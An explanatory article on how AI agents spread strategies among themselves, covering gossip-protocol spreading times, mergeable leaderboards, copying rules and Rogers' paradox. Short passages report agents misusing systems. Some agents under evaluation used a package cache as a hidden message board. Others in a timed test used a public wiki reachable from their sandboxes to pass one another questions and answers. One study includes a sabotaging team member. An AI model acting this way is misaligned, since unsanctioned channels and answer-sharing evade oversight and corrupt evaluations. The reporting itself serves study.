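# How AI agents copy one another's strategies in peer-to-peer networks

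## What it means for AI agents to copy one another's strategies

An AI agent is a program, often built on a language model, that acts on a task, observes the results and can change how it acts. Agents that work on similar problems can each search for a good method alone or copy one that worked for another agent. This copying is a form of cultural transmission, in which individuals learn behaviour from others rather than inheriting it or discovering it alone. Researchers have modelled cultural transmission among people since 1973. They now study it in software too, because language-model agents run side by side in large numbers and can read and reuse one another's text and code.

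In a hypothetical example, five agents, A to E, each have a copy of the same image-compression program and the job of making it faster. A run takes 60 seconds with the initial settings. Agent A tries handling the images in batches of 64 instead of 8, and its run drops to 40 seconds. A sends this result to B and C, the two agents it can reach. B tries the larger batch on its own copy, gets the same speedup and keeps the change. C reads the message too, but it is halfway through testing a memory setting and leaves its batch size alone. B tells D, which switches to the larger batch. E exchanges messages only with D, which doesn't pass the result on, so E's runs still take 60 seconds when the work ends.

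The larger batch size spread in four steps: discovery, delivery, adoption and forwarding. Agent A discovered it. Delivery happens when the news reaches another agent, whether or not that agent uses it. Adoption happens when an agent switches to a strategy it received, as B and D did and C did not. Forwarding is separate from adoption. If B had adopted the larger batch but had not passed it on, D would have stayed at 60 seconds. C could have forwarded the message without using the setting.

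A strategy is any reusable way of doing a task that one agent can take from another, such as a setting like the batch size, a piece of code, a plan or a policy. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) studies a richer kind, the skill file, which is a written procedure that an agent reads when it solves a task. In each round of the experiment, an agent could revise one of its own files, copy the file a peer had just used, or do neither, and then it chose a file to work with. Nobody asked the agents to collaborate, and each earned reward only for its own tasks. Even so, in groups running the model GPT-OSS-120B, 83% of the files in use at the end had been revised by one agent, then copied and revised again by another. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the figure was 57%.

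### Peers and coordinators

In a peer-to-peer network, each agent exchanges information directly with some of the others, called its neighbours. A's neighbours are B and C, and E's only neighbour is D. A central coordinator is a person, server or agent that decides for the others what to share, whom to copy or which strategy to adopt. If a sixth program had collected all five run times and ordered every agent to use the best setting, C and E would have switched along with the rest. The outcome would then have depended on one program's measurements instead of a series of local decisions.

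A coordinator need not give orders. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of players who combine elements to discover new ones, and added a program that reads what every player holds and remembers, then selects which memories to send to whom. The players still choose their own moves, but the program is a central coordinator because it determines what each player hears. The best such program raised the number of discoveries by up to 37% over standard sharing patterns. When the researchers kept its timing and links but sent randomly chosen memories, the advantage disappeared. So seeing the whole group's state is valuable, and peers have to manage without it, as A does in the example, where it doesn't know that E exists.

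### Messages, stores and traces

Agents without a coordinator can reach one another in three ways. With direct messages, the sender picks the recipients, as A did. In a common store, such as a message board, a wiki or a shared folder, any agent may read and write, and the writer does not know who, if anyone, will read an entry. Agents can also respond to traces that others leave in a shared environment while doing their own work. This would have happened if A had saved its new configuration in a shared code repository as part of its work and B had noticed the change.

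Biologists call coordination through traces stigmergy, a term from studies of termites building nests. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) divides stigmergy into four parts, following the theorist Francis Heylighen: an agent that acts, a medium that holds traces, the trace itself, and a rule linking the trace to what agents do next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model agents coordinating this way through shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents extended objects that earlier agents had made, creating lineages of objects.

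Whether something is a store or a trace depends less on the technology than on what the agents know about it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a small shared database but described it to each one as its own scratch space. Two of the four held complementary halves of a sum or product, and no instruction mentioned other agents. An agent saved its half for its own use, and its partner found it. Both members of the pair reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. No pair succeeded in either version when the agents had identical-looking private databases.

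Agents can also turn a system built for another purpose into a way to communicate. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI discovered that they could create directory names in a software package cache that other agents could read, and they began using the cache as a message board. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

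A common store holds entries but makes no decisions, so it is not a coordinator. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a system with both. Agents file problems and code changes on a shared board, and a separate manager agent assigns work through it. Without the manager, the agents would have to choose their own tasks from the board.

The design of a shared store can shape what agents copy. In June 2026, many AI agents in a timed test found that a small public wiki accepted edits from inside their sandboxes, and they used it to pass one another questions and answers. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, reconstructed what each agent could see before it wrote. The wiki had no index, only a list of recent edits with the newest at the top. When an agent added to an existing page that it had not edited before, that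 page appeared in the 100 most recent lines of the list 89% of the time, and a page that filled a fifth of those lines received about a fifth of the choices. The logs record what agents wrote but not what they read, so the study can only link what the list displayed to what the agents did. Nobody steered the agents to those pages, but a list in a different order, such as by how often an answer proved right, would have put different pages in front of them.

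### Where the ideas come from

The oldest of the three sources is the study of cultural evolution. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), a history that Marcus Feldman co-wrote, dates the field's mathematics to two models that Feldman and the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza published in 1973. They treated cultural traits as passing from person to person somewhat as genes do, but by more routes. In their 1981 book, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, they compared transmission from parent to child, teacher to student and peer to peer, and worked out how fast each changes a population and how much variety it leaves. Their definition of culture, which *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* quotes, includes traits learned "by any process of nongenetic transmission", so it covers a batch size that one program copies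 from another.

Boyd and Richerson, who came to the subject from ecology and anthropology, brought in the psychology of the learner in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). People copy selectively, and a mild preference for whatever the majority does can change which behaviors a population ends up with. Researchers now apply this kind of model directly to AI. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users of AI assistants, and the less successful users imitate the more successful ones.

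An agent's closest equivalent to human inheritance is the training of its underlying model. Five copies of one model share habits before they exchange any messages, so two agents that do the same thing may not have copied each other. If E had discovered batches of 64 by itself, the number of agents using that setting would have risen without any additional copying.

Many of the techniques come from distributed computing. In gossip protocols, each machine exchanges information with a few peers at a time, so that news reaches many computers without relying on one server. Abrahamsson and colleagues trace their common database to Linda, a system in which David Gelernter and Nicholas Carriero let otherwise independent processes coordinate by putting data into a shared space and taking it out.

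In multi-agent learning, the study of programs that learn in one another's presence, Ryan Lowe and colleagues showed in 2019 that a message can carry information about its sender without changing what the receiver does. They called carrying such information positive signalling and changing the receiver's behaviour positive listening, and argued that researchers should measure the two separately.

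### Hearing of a strategy, using it and agreeing on it

The corresponding distinction for the spread of strategies is among delivery, adoption and convergence. Convergence is the state in which nearly all agents use the same strategy, whether or not it is the best one. At the end of the example, A has found the 40-second setting and three other agents have received it, but only three of the five agents use it, so the group has not converged.

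Even when agents write freely, their messages can go unread. Eichhorn and colleagues ran groups of five copies of one model, in which each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions from a limited number of test points. The agents had a message board but were not told to use it. Copies of Google's Argon 4 benefited most from the board, with their average score rising from 0.629 without it to 0.943 with it, where 1 is perfect. Copies of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also posted, but when all five agents shared the same functions and had 16 or 32 test points for each, no agent read any of those posts. Most Fable agents checked the board while it was empty, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end.

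In the shared-database experiment, GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs when their instructions told them to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without that sentence, they did so in 1 run of 50. They inspected the database once at the start, before anyone had written to it, and did not go back.

An agent may see information and still not act on it. When Eichhorn and colleagues replaced the board with a note in a shared folder asking for data, 149 of 150 agents running GPT-6 Luna came across the request, and none wrote anything. Declining can also be the right decision, so a high rate of adoption is not good in itself. In an experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, one agent worked out that the answer to its problem was 52, then found 77 stored under the name it had used. Another agent had saved the answer to a different problem there. The first agent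 judged the stored value wrong and submitted 52.

A more common worry is that the group hears a better answer and does not use it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss test questions for four rounds and then vote. Even when the researchers named the member with the most expertise on the question, the teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, depending on the benchmark. In the transcripts, agents compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's. The same habit meant that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage. The models were from 2025 and earlier, and the size of the gap may well have changed since.

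An agent can also try to use what it received and get it wrong. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, sent a model a complete table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries in a compact code and asked it for one of them. The model answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it had eight times as much room to reason, so the message was sufficient and the model had misread it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) supports this with a larger set of recorded runs, in which poor information sharing appears in 29 runs and ignored or weakly challenged evidence in 156. The second category includes both good evidence that agents neglected and bad evidence that they failed to challenge, so the two counts don't show precisely how often agents failed to share information compared with how often they failed to use it.

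Convergence raises a different problem, because the group can end up with a poor strategy even when every delivery and adoption succeeds. In the example, if D found a 50-second setting on the first day and all five agents switched to it and stopped searching, none of them would ever try batches of 64. Jha and colleagues measured something close to this by tracing each skill file back to the first revision it descended from. When five GPT-OSS agents worked alone, their final files came from an average of 4.8 separate starting points. When they could copy one another, all five files came from a single one. For GLM, the number fell from 5 to 2.3. Copying increased agreement in both cases, but neither model was clearly more accurate with copying than without it when the groups compared had used the same amount of computation for learning.

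## How gossip carries a finding to every agent

A group can't converge on a strategy that some of its members never hear of, as E never heard of the larger batch size. A could try to message every agent directly, but it would need an accurate list of them all, and any failed message would leave an agent out. A gossip protocol works without a full list or perfect delivery because each agent keeps exchanging news with a few peers, often chosen at random.

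*Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989), first presented in 1987, describes the method. The team worked at Xerox, which kept copies of a directory of names and addresses on several hundred servers. When two servers found that their copies disagreed, they mailed the correct entry to every other server, and a directory with 300 copies could generate 90,000 messages in one night. The network broke down under the load. The team dropped the mailing step and redesigned the exchanges between pairs of servers so that each server picked its partners at random but favoured those nearby.

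### One round of gossip

In each round, an agent chooses a peer and the two compare their records. To save traffic, they can first compare checksums, short codes computed from everything each has stored, and look further only if the codes differ. If one agent has a finding that the other lacks, it sends a copy. In the next round, both choose new peers and repeat the process.

Under push, an agent that has the finding contacts a peer and sends it, as A did when it messaged B and C. Under pull, an agent that lacks the finding contacts a peer and asks for it. An agent that checks a message board for new posts is pulling. Pulling works only if the agent keeps asking, which the GPT-6 Astra agents with the shared database rarely did unprompted. Under push-pull, every agent contacts a peer, and if only one of the two has the finding, that agent shares it with the other.

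### From one agent to a thousand

Suppose one of 1,000 agents has a finding, any agent can call any other, and they use push. In the first round the informed agent tells one other, and in the second round those two tell two more. The number of informed agents keeps doubling as long as few calls reach an agent that already has the finding. With 8 agents informed, the chance that a given call reaches one of them is below 1%.

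The doubling stops when most calls reach agents that already know. Let u be the share of agents still uninformed. An uninformed agent stays that way only if every informed agent calls somebody else. In a large group, the probability of this is about e^−(1−u), so the uninformed share after the round is about u × e^−(1−u). When nearly everyone knows, this is about 0.37u, so each round informs about 63% of the remaining agents. It takes about log₂(n) rounds of doubling to inform a large part of a group of n agents, and about ln(n) more to reach the last ones. For 1,000 agents, that is about 10 + 7 = 17 rounds.

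Pull reaches the last agents much faster than push. If u is the share of agents still uninformed, an uninformed agent has probability u of calling another uninformed agent and learning nothing, so the share falls to about u² after one round. If 100 of the 1,000 agents are still uninformed, about 10 remain after one more round and probably none after two. With push, the number would fall from 100 to about 41, 16, 6, 2 and 1 over five rounds. Early on, the number of informed agents grows as fast on average with pull as with push, but less reliably, because the one informed agent has to wait for a call. There is a 37% chance that none of the other 999 agents calls it in the first round.

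Alan Frieze and Geoffrey Grimmett first proved that push takes about log₂(n) + ln(n) rounds, and Boris Pittel narrowed the margin of error. Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser (2020), in *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph*, showed that the average is about 1.18 rounds above that formula, which makes it 18 rounds for 1,000 agents. Doerr and Kostrygin (2023), in *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited*, derived the average times for all three rules with a single method, both when every call succeeds and when some fail at random. Their formulas are exact up to a constant number of rounds that does not grow with the group. Without that constant, they give these times:

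| Rule | Rounds for n agents | For 1,000 agents | For 1,000 agents if half of all calls fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | log₂(n) + ln(n) | 17 | 31 |
| Pull | log₂(n) + log₂(ln n) | 13 | 27 |
| Push-pull | log₃(n) + log₂(ln n) | 9 | 16 |

Push-pull starts fastest because each informed agent makes one call and receives about one, so the number of informed agents roughly triples each round. Losing half of all calls less than doubles the time needed to reach every agent under push and push-pull, and slightly more than doubles it under pull. The losses also stop the uninformed fraction from squaring each round near the end, because an agent that calls an informed peer may still fail to get through.

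These times assume that every agent can call every other. Suppose instead that the 1,000 agents form a ring and each can call only the agent on its left or right. Under push, the informed agents form an unbroken stretch of the ring, and only the two at its ends have an uninformed neighbour. Each of them picks that neighbour half the time, so the stretch grows by about one agent per round and the news needs about 1,000 rounds instead of 17 to reach everyone. Even if every agent told both neighbours in every round, the news would take 500 rounds to reach the far side of the ring. Proofs about agents that recommend options to one another also use spreading times like these.

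### Knowing when to stop

No agent can see whether every other agent has heard the news, so each needs a local rule for when to stop repeating it. Demers and colleagues had each site stop after it had contacted a set number of sites that already knew. In simulations with 1,000 sites, stopping after one such contact left 18% of the sites without the news. Stopping after two left 3.7%, and stopping after five left 0.12% and took 6.7 messages per site. In each case, the last site to hear the news heard it after about 17 rounds, close to the result of the formula for push.

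The share of sites that miss an update is about e^−m, where m is the average number of messages that each site sends, so each additional message per site cuts that share by about 63%. Demers and colleagues recommended also running a slower process in the background, in which pairs of sites occasionally compare everything they hold, so that every site eventually receives the updates it missed.

### GossipSub

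Many peer-to-peer systems now use GossipSub, a protocol that sends full messages to a few neighbours and only announces them to others. Vyzovitis, Napora and colleagues, who describe it in *GossipSub* (2020), designed it for the blockchains Filecoin and Ethereum, where thousands of computers have to receive each new block within seconds. Bitcoin uses a simpler method in which every node forwards everything to all its connections. The team cites an estimate that this uses up to 350 gigabytes of data a month for a well-connected node.

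In GossipSub, each node keeps a small set of neighbours, called its mesh, for each topic. The 2020 design sets a target of 8 neighbours and allows between 6 and 12. A node that publishes a message sends it in full to its mesh neighbours, which store it and forward it to theirs. If every node has 8 neighbours, a message can reach 8 nodes in the first step, 56 more in the second and 392 more in the third, though in practice the neighbourhoods overlap. Nodes keep a record of recently seen messages and ignore repeats.

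Once a second, each node also sends a list of recent message identifiers to randomly selected nodes outside its mesh. A node that receives an unfamiliar identifier requests the full message. Nodes therefore push messages within the mesh, and pull serves as a backup for nodes that the mesh missed. In the 2020 design, a node announces each message in three successive rounds, each time to a quarter of the peers it knows outside its mesh, so each of those peers has a 58% chance of receiving at least one announcement from that node.

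Having more neighbours spreads a message faster but uses more bandwidth. The default is 6 in libp2p, a widely used implementation, according to its guide *What is Publish/Subscribe*. Ethereum uses 8 and sends announcements to 12 more nodes, according to *On the Robustness of Gossip Protocols in Modern Blockchains* (2026). The evolutionary-search experiments in *DEI* (2026) ran on GossipSub with 3 neighbours.

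Each node also scores its neighbours on how promptly they deliver messages and whether those messages are valid, and replaces those that score badly. Nodes don't share these scores, and no node sees the whole network. When agents exchange strategies, a neighbour that quickly forwards bad advice will score well unless the application adds its own validity test, such as rerunning the code. GossipSub also leaves it to the application to find a new node's first peers, often from a published list of starting nodes. That list is a central point of contact, though it doesn't control what agents copy.

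### Leaderboards that merge in any order

Gossip delivers messages late, repeatedly and in a different order to each agent. A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is a way of storing data that tolerates this. Each agent can change its own copy without asking the others. Copies can be merged in any order, any number of times, with the same result. Hyperspace, a network of AI research agents, combines GossipSub with leaderboards stored as CRDTs.

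The simplest such leaderboard keeps only the highest score seen so far and the strategy that earned it. Suppose agents score a setting by dividing the image program's old running time by its new one. A's batches of 64 cut the run from 60 seconds to 40 and score 1.5, and another setting that D found scores 1.2. E ends up with 1.5 whichever score arrives first, because it replaces 1.2 with 1.5 but ignores 1.2 if it already has 1.5. A second copy of either message changes nothing, whereas an average would count the repeated score twice.

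The rule gives every agent the same record because an agent that holds the highest score never replaces it. That score spreads like any other piece of news, reaching 1,000 agents in about 17 rounds of push, and displaces lower scores wherever it arrives. Once the agents stop posting new scores, every copy of the record ends up with the highest score, as long as a chain of successful exchanges connects each agent to one that holds it. Nobody has to collect the scores or announce a winner. The agents do need a fixed way to break ties, such as preferring the strategy whose name comes first in the alphabet, or two copies could permanently show different strategies with the same score.

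The same reasoning covers larger tables. If a table has one row per agent, two copies merge by keeping the higher score in each row. Agents can count the group's experiments in a similar way. Each agent raises only the number in its own row, copies merge by keeping the larger number in each row, and any agent can add up the rows to get the total. The agents are certain to share the same record, but it may be wrong, because a score that is too high by luck or mistake spreads as well as an accurate one.

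A mistaken record is also hard to remove. If A discovers that its 1.5 was a measurement error and deletes it, the next peer that still has the old entry will give it back. Demers and colleagues saw deleted entries "resurrected" this way at Xerox. Their solution was the death certificate, a dated notice of the deletion that spreads like any other update and cancels the old copies it reaches. Servers can't keep these notices forever, and a server that has been offline for longer than the others keep them can spread the old entry again. The team proposed that most servers discard a notice after a set time, such as 30 days, while a few keep dormant copies to reactivate if the old entry reappears.

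### Stale news, lost context and limited attention

The Xerox servers merged entries differently, keeping the one with the newest timestamp. This works for addresses, where the latest value is normally right, but on a leaderboard it would let a mediocre new result replace a better old one. Keeping the highest score, however, can preserve an outdated result. If an update to the image program makes batches of 64 slow, the old score of 1.5 stays at the top until a new measurement beats it. Agents can avoid this by attaching the program's version to each score and comparing only scores for the same version, but then they have to notice which changes matter.

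A short record also leaves out the conditions that made a strategy work. E can't tell from "Batches of 64, score 1.5" that A has twice as much memory. Adding such details makes messages longer. Language-model agents may also summarise a finding instead of forwarding it exactly, whereas the proofs about spreading times and merging assume exact copies. After ten retellings, all 1,000 agents may have heard different versions of the finding about batch sizes.

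Gossip copes well with agents that leave, once a finding has begun to spread. If A disappears before telling anyone, its finding is lost, but after five rounds of push about 32 agents have it, and losing any one of them hardly matters. GossipSub nodes check their meshes every second and replace neighbours that have left. *On the Robustness of Gossip Protocols in Modern Blockchains* reports that GossipSub did better than a purely random network in tests that included hostile nodes. The random network failed to reach the number of nodes the blockchain needs to agree whenever the rate of joining and leaving was 5% or more.

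Most of the formulas assume that an agent can answer any number of calls in one round, but in practice agents can handle only so many. When Doerr and Kostrygin let each agent answer only one call per round, the time for push-pull rose from about 9 rounds to about 12 for 1,000 agents. Near the end, informed agents keep calling others that already know, and those calls block requests from the few that don't. They propose that informed agents stop calling once the news reaches a certain age, about eight rounds in this case, and only answer from then on.

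Even when gossip delivers every finding to every agent, each agent has a lot to read. If 1,000 agents each announce one finding per hour, each receives a finding about every 3.6 seconds. A server can merge a number in that time, but a language-model agent that has to read each finding, judge it and perhaps test it would have little time for anything else.

### Proposals for language-model agents

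In *Revisiting Gossip Protocols*, Habiba and Khan (2025) argue that gossip should supplement the protocols that language-model agents already use. These include the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets one agent hand a task to another. In both, an agent has to know whom to contact and what to ask for. With gossip running in the background, agents could learn about new peers, open tasks and failures without asking. Habiba and Khan would still use direct messages or a stricter protocol for anything that requires immediate agreement or a fixed order of events.

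By one estimate, made in response to the objection that gossip is too slow, 25,000 agents can all hear a piece of news in 15 rounds if each one contacts three others per round. At one round per second, that takes 15 seconds. The estimate is plausible, since Doerr and Kostrygin's formula for push gossip with three calls per round gives about 11 rounds, plus a constant.

Much of their agenda concerns the weaknesses above. Agents would learn to compress what they know and send only what is relevant to the group's current goals. Each message would carry its age, an expiry date and a signature showing who wrote it. An agent could also wait to act on a claim until it had heard it from several independent peers. But independence is hard to establish in a gossip network, because three neighbours may all be repeating one agent's message. A signature helps only if it identifies the original source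 and not just the last agent to forward the claim.

*A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (Khan, Habiba and Khan, 2025) proposes a design in which agents share findings by gossip. Each agent would keep a store of facts and a changing list of peers, exchange facts by push-pull, reconcile contradictions and give urgent news priority. In the paper's example, an inspection agent in a factory notices a rise in defects at one workstation. After the news spreads by gossip, one agent sends parts elsewhere, another slows the assembly arm and a third arranges a repair.

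Khan and colleagues' design depends on a merge rule that they have not worked out. Agents can merge two scores by keeping the higher one, but two written procedures or two descriptions of a factory have no obvious order. Khan and colleagues suggest merging such material by meaning, and they model the effect with an equation in which the total disagreement among agents shrinks by a fixed fraction each round. The equation assumes that the merging works, yet they warn in their limitations that repeated merging may blur distinctions and spread outdated intentions.

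Both papers set out a research agenda without testing whether agents adopt what they hear. The second paper's introduction mentions benchmark results, but its experimental section states that it "does not report empirical results" and describes simulations still to be run, with five factory machines and with ten drones and ground robots. Most of the planned measurements concern how fast news travels, how old it is when an agent acts, how much network traffic it takes and how well the group recovers from failures. None would show whether an agent switches to a better strategy after hearing of it.

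## How an agent decides whether to copy

When agents receive a finding through gossip, some may adopt it and others may not, as with B and C and the larger batch size. Researchers model these choices with copying rules, which give the probability that an agent switches to a strategy based on what it sees other agents using and, under some rules, how well they are doing.

### The copying rules

Under proportional copying, an agent adopts the strategy of one randomly chosen agent, regardless of that agent's results. If x is the share of agents that use batches of 64, the copying agent will use batches of 64 with probability x.

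Under conformist copying, an agent adopts the majority's option with a probability greater than the share of agents using it. In a simple version, each agent looks at three others and adopts whatever at least two of them use. If a share x of agents use an option, the probability of adopting it is 3x² − 2x³, which is 78% when x is 70% but only 2.8% when x is 10%. The simulations in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* use a stricter version, in which an agent copies another only if more than half of the others share that agent's choice. Both versions hold back every new discovery, good or bad, because every discovery starts out rare.

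Under payoff-based copying, an agent is more likely to copy another the better that agent's result appears. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, the economist Karl Schlag (1996) worked out which rule of this kind is best for an agent that remembers nothing from earlier rounds and sees one other agent's choice and latest result. He looked for rules that never lower the expected result, whatever the strategies are really worth. Under all such rules, an agent switches only to strategies it has seen, since an unseen one might be the worst available. The best of them is proportional imitation, in which an agent never copies another that did worse, and copies one that did better with probability proportional to the difference between their results.

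The number s is the agent's readiness to switch. It can't exceed 1 divided by the range of possible results, or some probabilities would be above 1. If scores in the image task lie between 0.5 and 3, the largest possible s is 1/2.5 = 0.4. With s = 0.4, an agent that scores 1.0 and sees another score 1.5 switches with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.

The Fermi rule, a formula from statistical physics, works with scores of any size. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, used it to set the probability of copying at q = 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other agent's score advantage and β is how sensitive the copier is to it. If β is zero, the agent copies half the time, whatever the scores. If β is very large, it almost always copies an agent with a higher score and almost never copies one with a lower score. At values in between, it sometimes copies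 an agent with a lower score. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) places the Fermi rule and a straight-line rule in one family, in which the probability of copying rises with the difference in scores.

Copy-the-best is the simplest rule that uses results, in which an agent adopts the strategy with the highest score it can see. The table compares the rules when batches of 64 really are better, scores are exact, s·d is 0.2, q is 0.6, and an agent using copy-the-best can see every score.

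| Rule | Expected share after one round | Starting from 10% | Starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional copying | x | 10% | 70% |
| Conformist copying (majority of three) | 3x² − 2x³ | 2.8% | 78.4% |
| Proportional imitation | x + s·d·x(1 − x) | 11.8% | 74.2% |
| Fermi rule | x + (2q − 1)·x(1 − x) | 11.8% | 74.2% |
| Copy-the-best | 1 | 100% | 100% |

### How fast a better strategy spreads

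The equation for proportional imitation follows from what has to happen for an agent to switch. The agent has to be using the worse strategy, which has probability 1 − x, and it has to look at an agent that uses the better one, which has probability x. It then switches with probability s·d, where d is the better strategy's advantage. With exact scores, nobody switches the other way, so the new share is

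x' = x + s·d·x(1 − x).

With s·d = 0.2 and a starting share of 1%, growth is slow at first. Each round adds about 20% to the number of users, because about one other agent sees each user per round and one in five of those agents switches. By comparison, the number of agents that have heard a piece of news doubles each round in the early stages of push gossip. If growth is treated as continuous, the odds x/(1 − x) grow by a factor of about e^0.2 per round and rise from 1/99 to 1, a 50% share, in about ln(99)/0.2 = 23 rounds. Applying the equation one round at a time gives a share of 42% after 23 rounds, 52% after 25 and 99% after 46.

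Real scores are noisy, but in a large group the equation still holds on average. Under proportional imitation, if agents A and B have different strategies, the probability that B copies A minus the probability that A copies B is always s times the gap between their scores. The noise in that gap averages out, leaving d.

Luck doesn't cancel out under the more obvious rule of copying anyone who did better. Suppose one method always scores 0.2, while another scores 1 in 40% of runs and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.4. When agents using different methods meet, the one with the steady method sees a better result and switches 40% of the time, while the other does so 60% of the time. Schlag proved that in cases like this, everyone in a very large group ends up with the worse method. Under proportional imitation with s = 1, an agent that sees a better score switches with a probability equal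 to the difference in scores. The chance of switching to the better method is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, and the chance of switching away from it is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. The better method therefore gains users on average, and the 20-point difference equals its average advantage in score.

Agents can get the same average growth without seeing anyone else's score. In a variant that Schlag describes, an agent looks only at its own score and copies whatever strategy it sees with a probability that rises from zero at the highest possible score to one at the lowest. The variant could suit messages that describe a method but leave out how well it worked. However, it causes more switching, including switches to worse strategies.

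### Copying without regard to quality

Proportional copying leaves every strategy's expected share unchanged. Chance still moves the actual shares up and down, and in a finite group with no new strategies, one agent's strategy eventually replaces all the others. In a group of 100, each agent is equally likely to be the source of that strategy, so a strategy held by only one agent has a 1% chance of taking over, however good it is.

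Those odds are much higher for a better strategy. According to the formula that Traulsen and colleagues derived for the Fermi rule, a strategy with one holder in 100 and the example's 20% growth rate takes over about one time in three. It can fail because its few early holders may copy something worse before anyone copies them. Under proportional imitation with exact scores, it can't be lost this way, because its holders never switch to a lower-scoring strategy.

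The neutral model adds innovation to proportional copying. At each choice, an agent invents something new with a small probability and otherwise copies at random. The whole group can never settle permanently on one option, but a few options become far more popular than the rest by chance alone. De Marzo and colleagues used a version in which 7% of choices were inventions to match the popularity of the name pieces that agents used on the June 2026 wiki.

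Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) proposed the neutral model as a null hypothesis, the pattern to expect if nobody prefers anything. Kandler and Shennan (2013) found that neutral copying did not adequately describe changes in pottery decoration in early Neolithic Central Europe. Under the neutral model, a strategy can become popular among AI agents without being better, so if 60 of 100 agents use the same batch size, that alone doesn't show that the setting is fast.

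### When copying pays

An agent that copies avoids the work of finding something out for itself. But some agent has to do that work, and what it finds can go out of date. Rogers (1988) showed in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* that these two facts can cancel the entire benefit of copying.

The argument concerns an imaginary species, the snerdwump, which chooses between two behaviours in a changing environment. In Rogers's illustration, the right behaviour scores 2 and the wrong one 0. Individual learners always work out which is right, but learning deducts 0.9 from their score, leaving 1.1. Copiers have nothing deducted and take the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. The environment has an 80% chance of resetting in each generation, after which either behaviour is equally likely to be right.

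A lone copier among individual learners earns 2 if no reset has occurred, which is 20% likely. Otherwise it has an even chance of being right and earns 1 on average. Its expected earnings are 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, which is more than an individual learner's 1.1, so natural selection favours copying.

As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy one another, and their information gets older. If p is the share of copiers, the chance that a behaviour goes back exactly t generations to an individual learner is p^(t−1) × (1 − p), and the chance of no reset since then is 0.2^t. Summing over all values of t gives copiers average earnings of

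1 + 0.2(1 − p)/(1 − 0.2p).

If everyone copied, copiers would earn 1.0 on average, no better than guessing, because nobody would be checking the environment. At p = 56%, they earn 1.1 and have lost their advantage, so the population settles there. Everyone then earns the same on average as if copying had never evolved. This result is known as Rogers' paradox, because people usually credit culture with human success.

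The paradox depends on each individual either always copying or always learning on its own. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, replied that individuals can copy first and explore only if the result disappoints. With Rogers's numbers, a population that does this would have an average payoff of 1.64. Copying gives 60% of individuals the right behaviour and a payoff of 2, while the other 40% have to explore, which reduces their payoff to 1.1. A simulation in *Rogers' paradox*, a programming guide, put copiers, individual learners and individuals that copy first into a population of 1,000. Those that copied first took over almost completely, and the population did better than individual learners alone would have.

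Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. Other strategies can displace it if copies are very inaccurate, the environment changes very quickly, or copying takes far more resources than exploring. It also works only if an agent can tell that a result is disappointing. Judging results is easy in the image task, where an agent can time a run, but much harder when a wrong answer looks like a right one.

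*Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* adds spatial structure (where individuals live) to the model and describes conditions under which pure copying raises average success. It also finds that copying can spread while lowering average success below what individual learners would achieve.

### The social learning strategies tournament

Rogers compared two simple types of learner. To test a much wider range, Rendell and colleagues ran a computer tournament, described in *Why Copy Others?* (2010), which offered €10,000 for the best learning strategy and received 104 entries. Each entry was a set of rules for simulated agents, which could choose from 100 behaviours. A few behaviours had high payoffs and most had low ones, and any payoff could change at any time.

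In each round, an agent made one of three moves. With Innovate, it learned the exact payoff of a random behaviour that it didn't know. With Observe, it saw a behaviour that another agent was using and an estimate of its payoff, either of which could be wrong. With Exploit, it used a behaviour that it knew and collected the payoff. Agents earned nothing in rounds they spent on Innovate or Observe. Each agent had about a 1 in 50 chance of dying in each round. Agents with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the replacements, which normally inherited their parent's rules. An entry's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. Every entry met every other in pairs, and then the ten best competed together under varied conditions.

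Entries that did a larger share of their learning through Observe did better, even though Innovate took no longer and was always accurate. The organisers had expected a mixture of copying and innovation to win. The winner, discountmachine, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, learned almost entirely by copying. When the researchers altered it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists. In a direct contest, the innovating version established itself only when payoffs had a 50% chance of changing each round.

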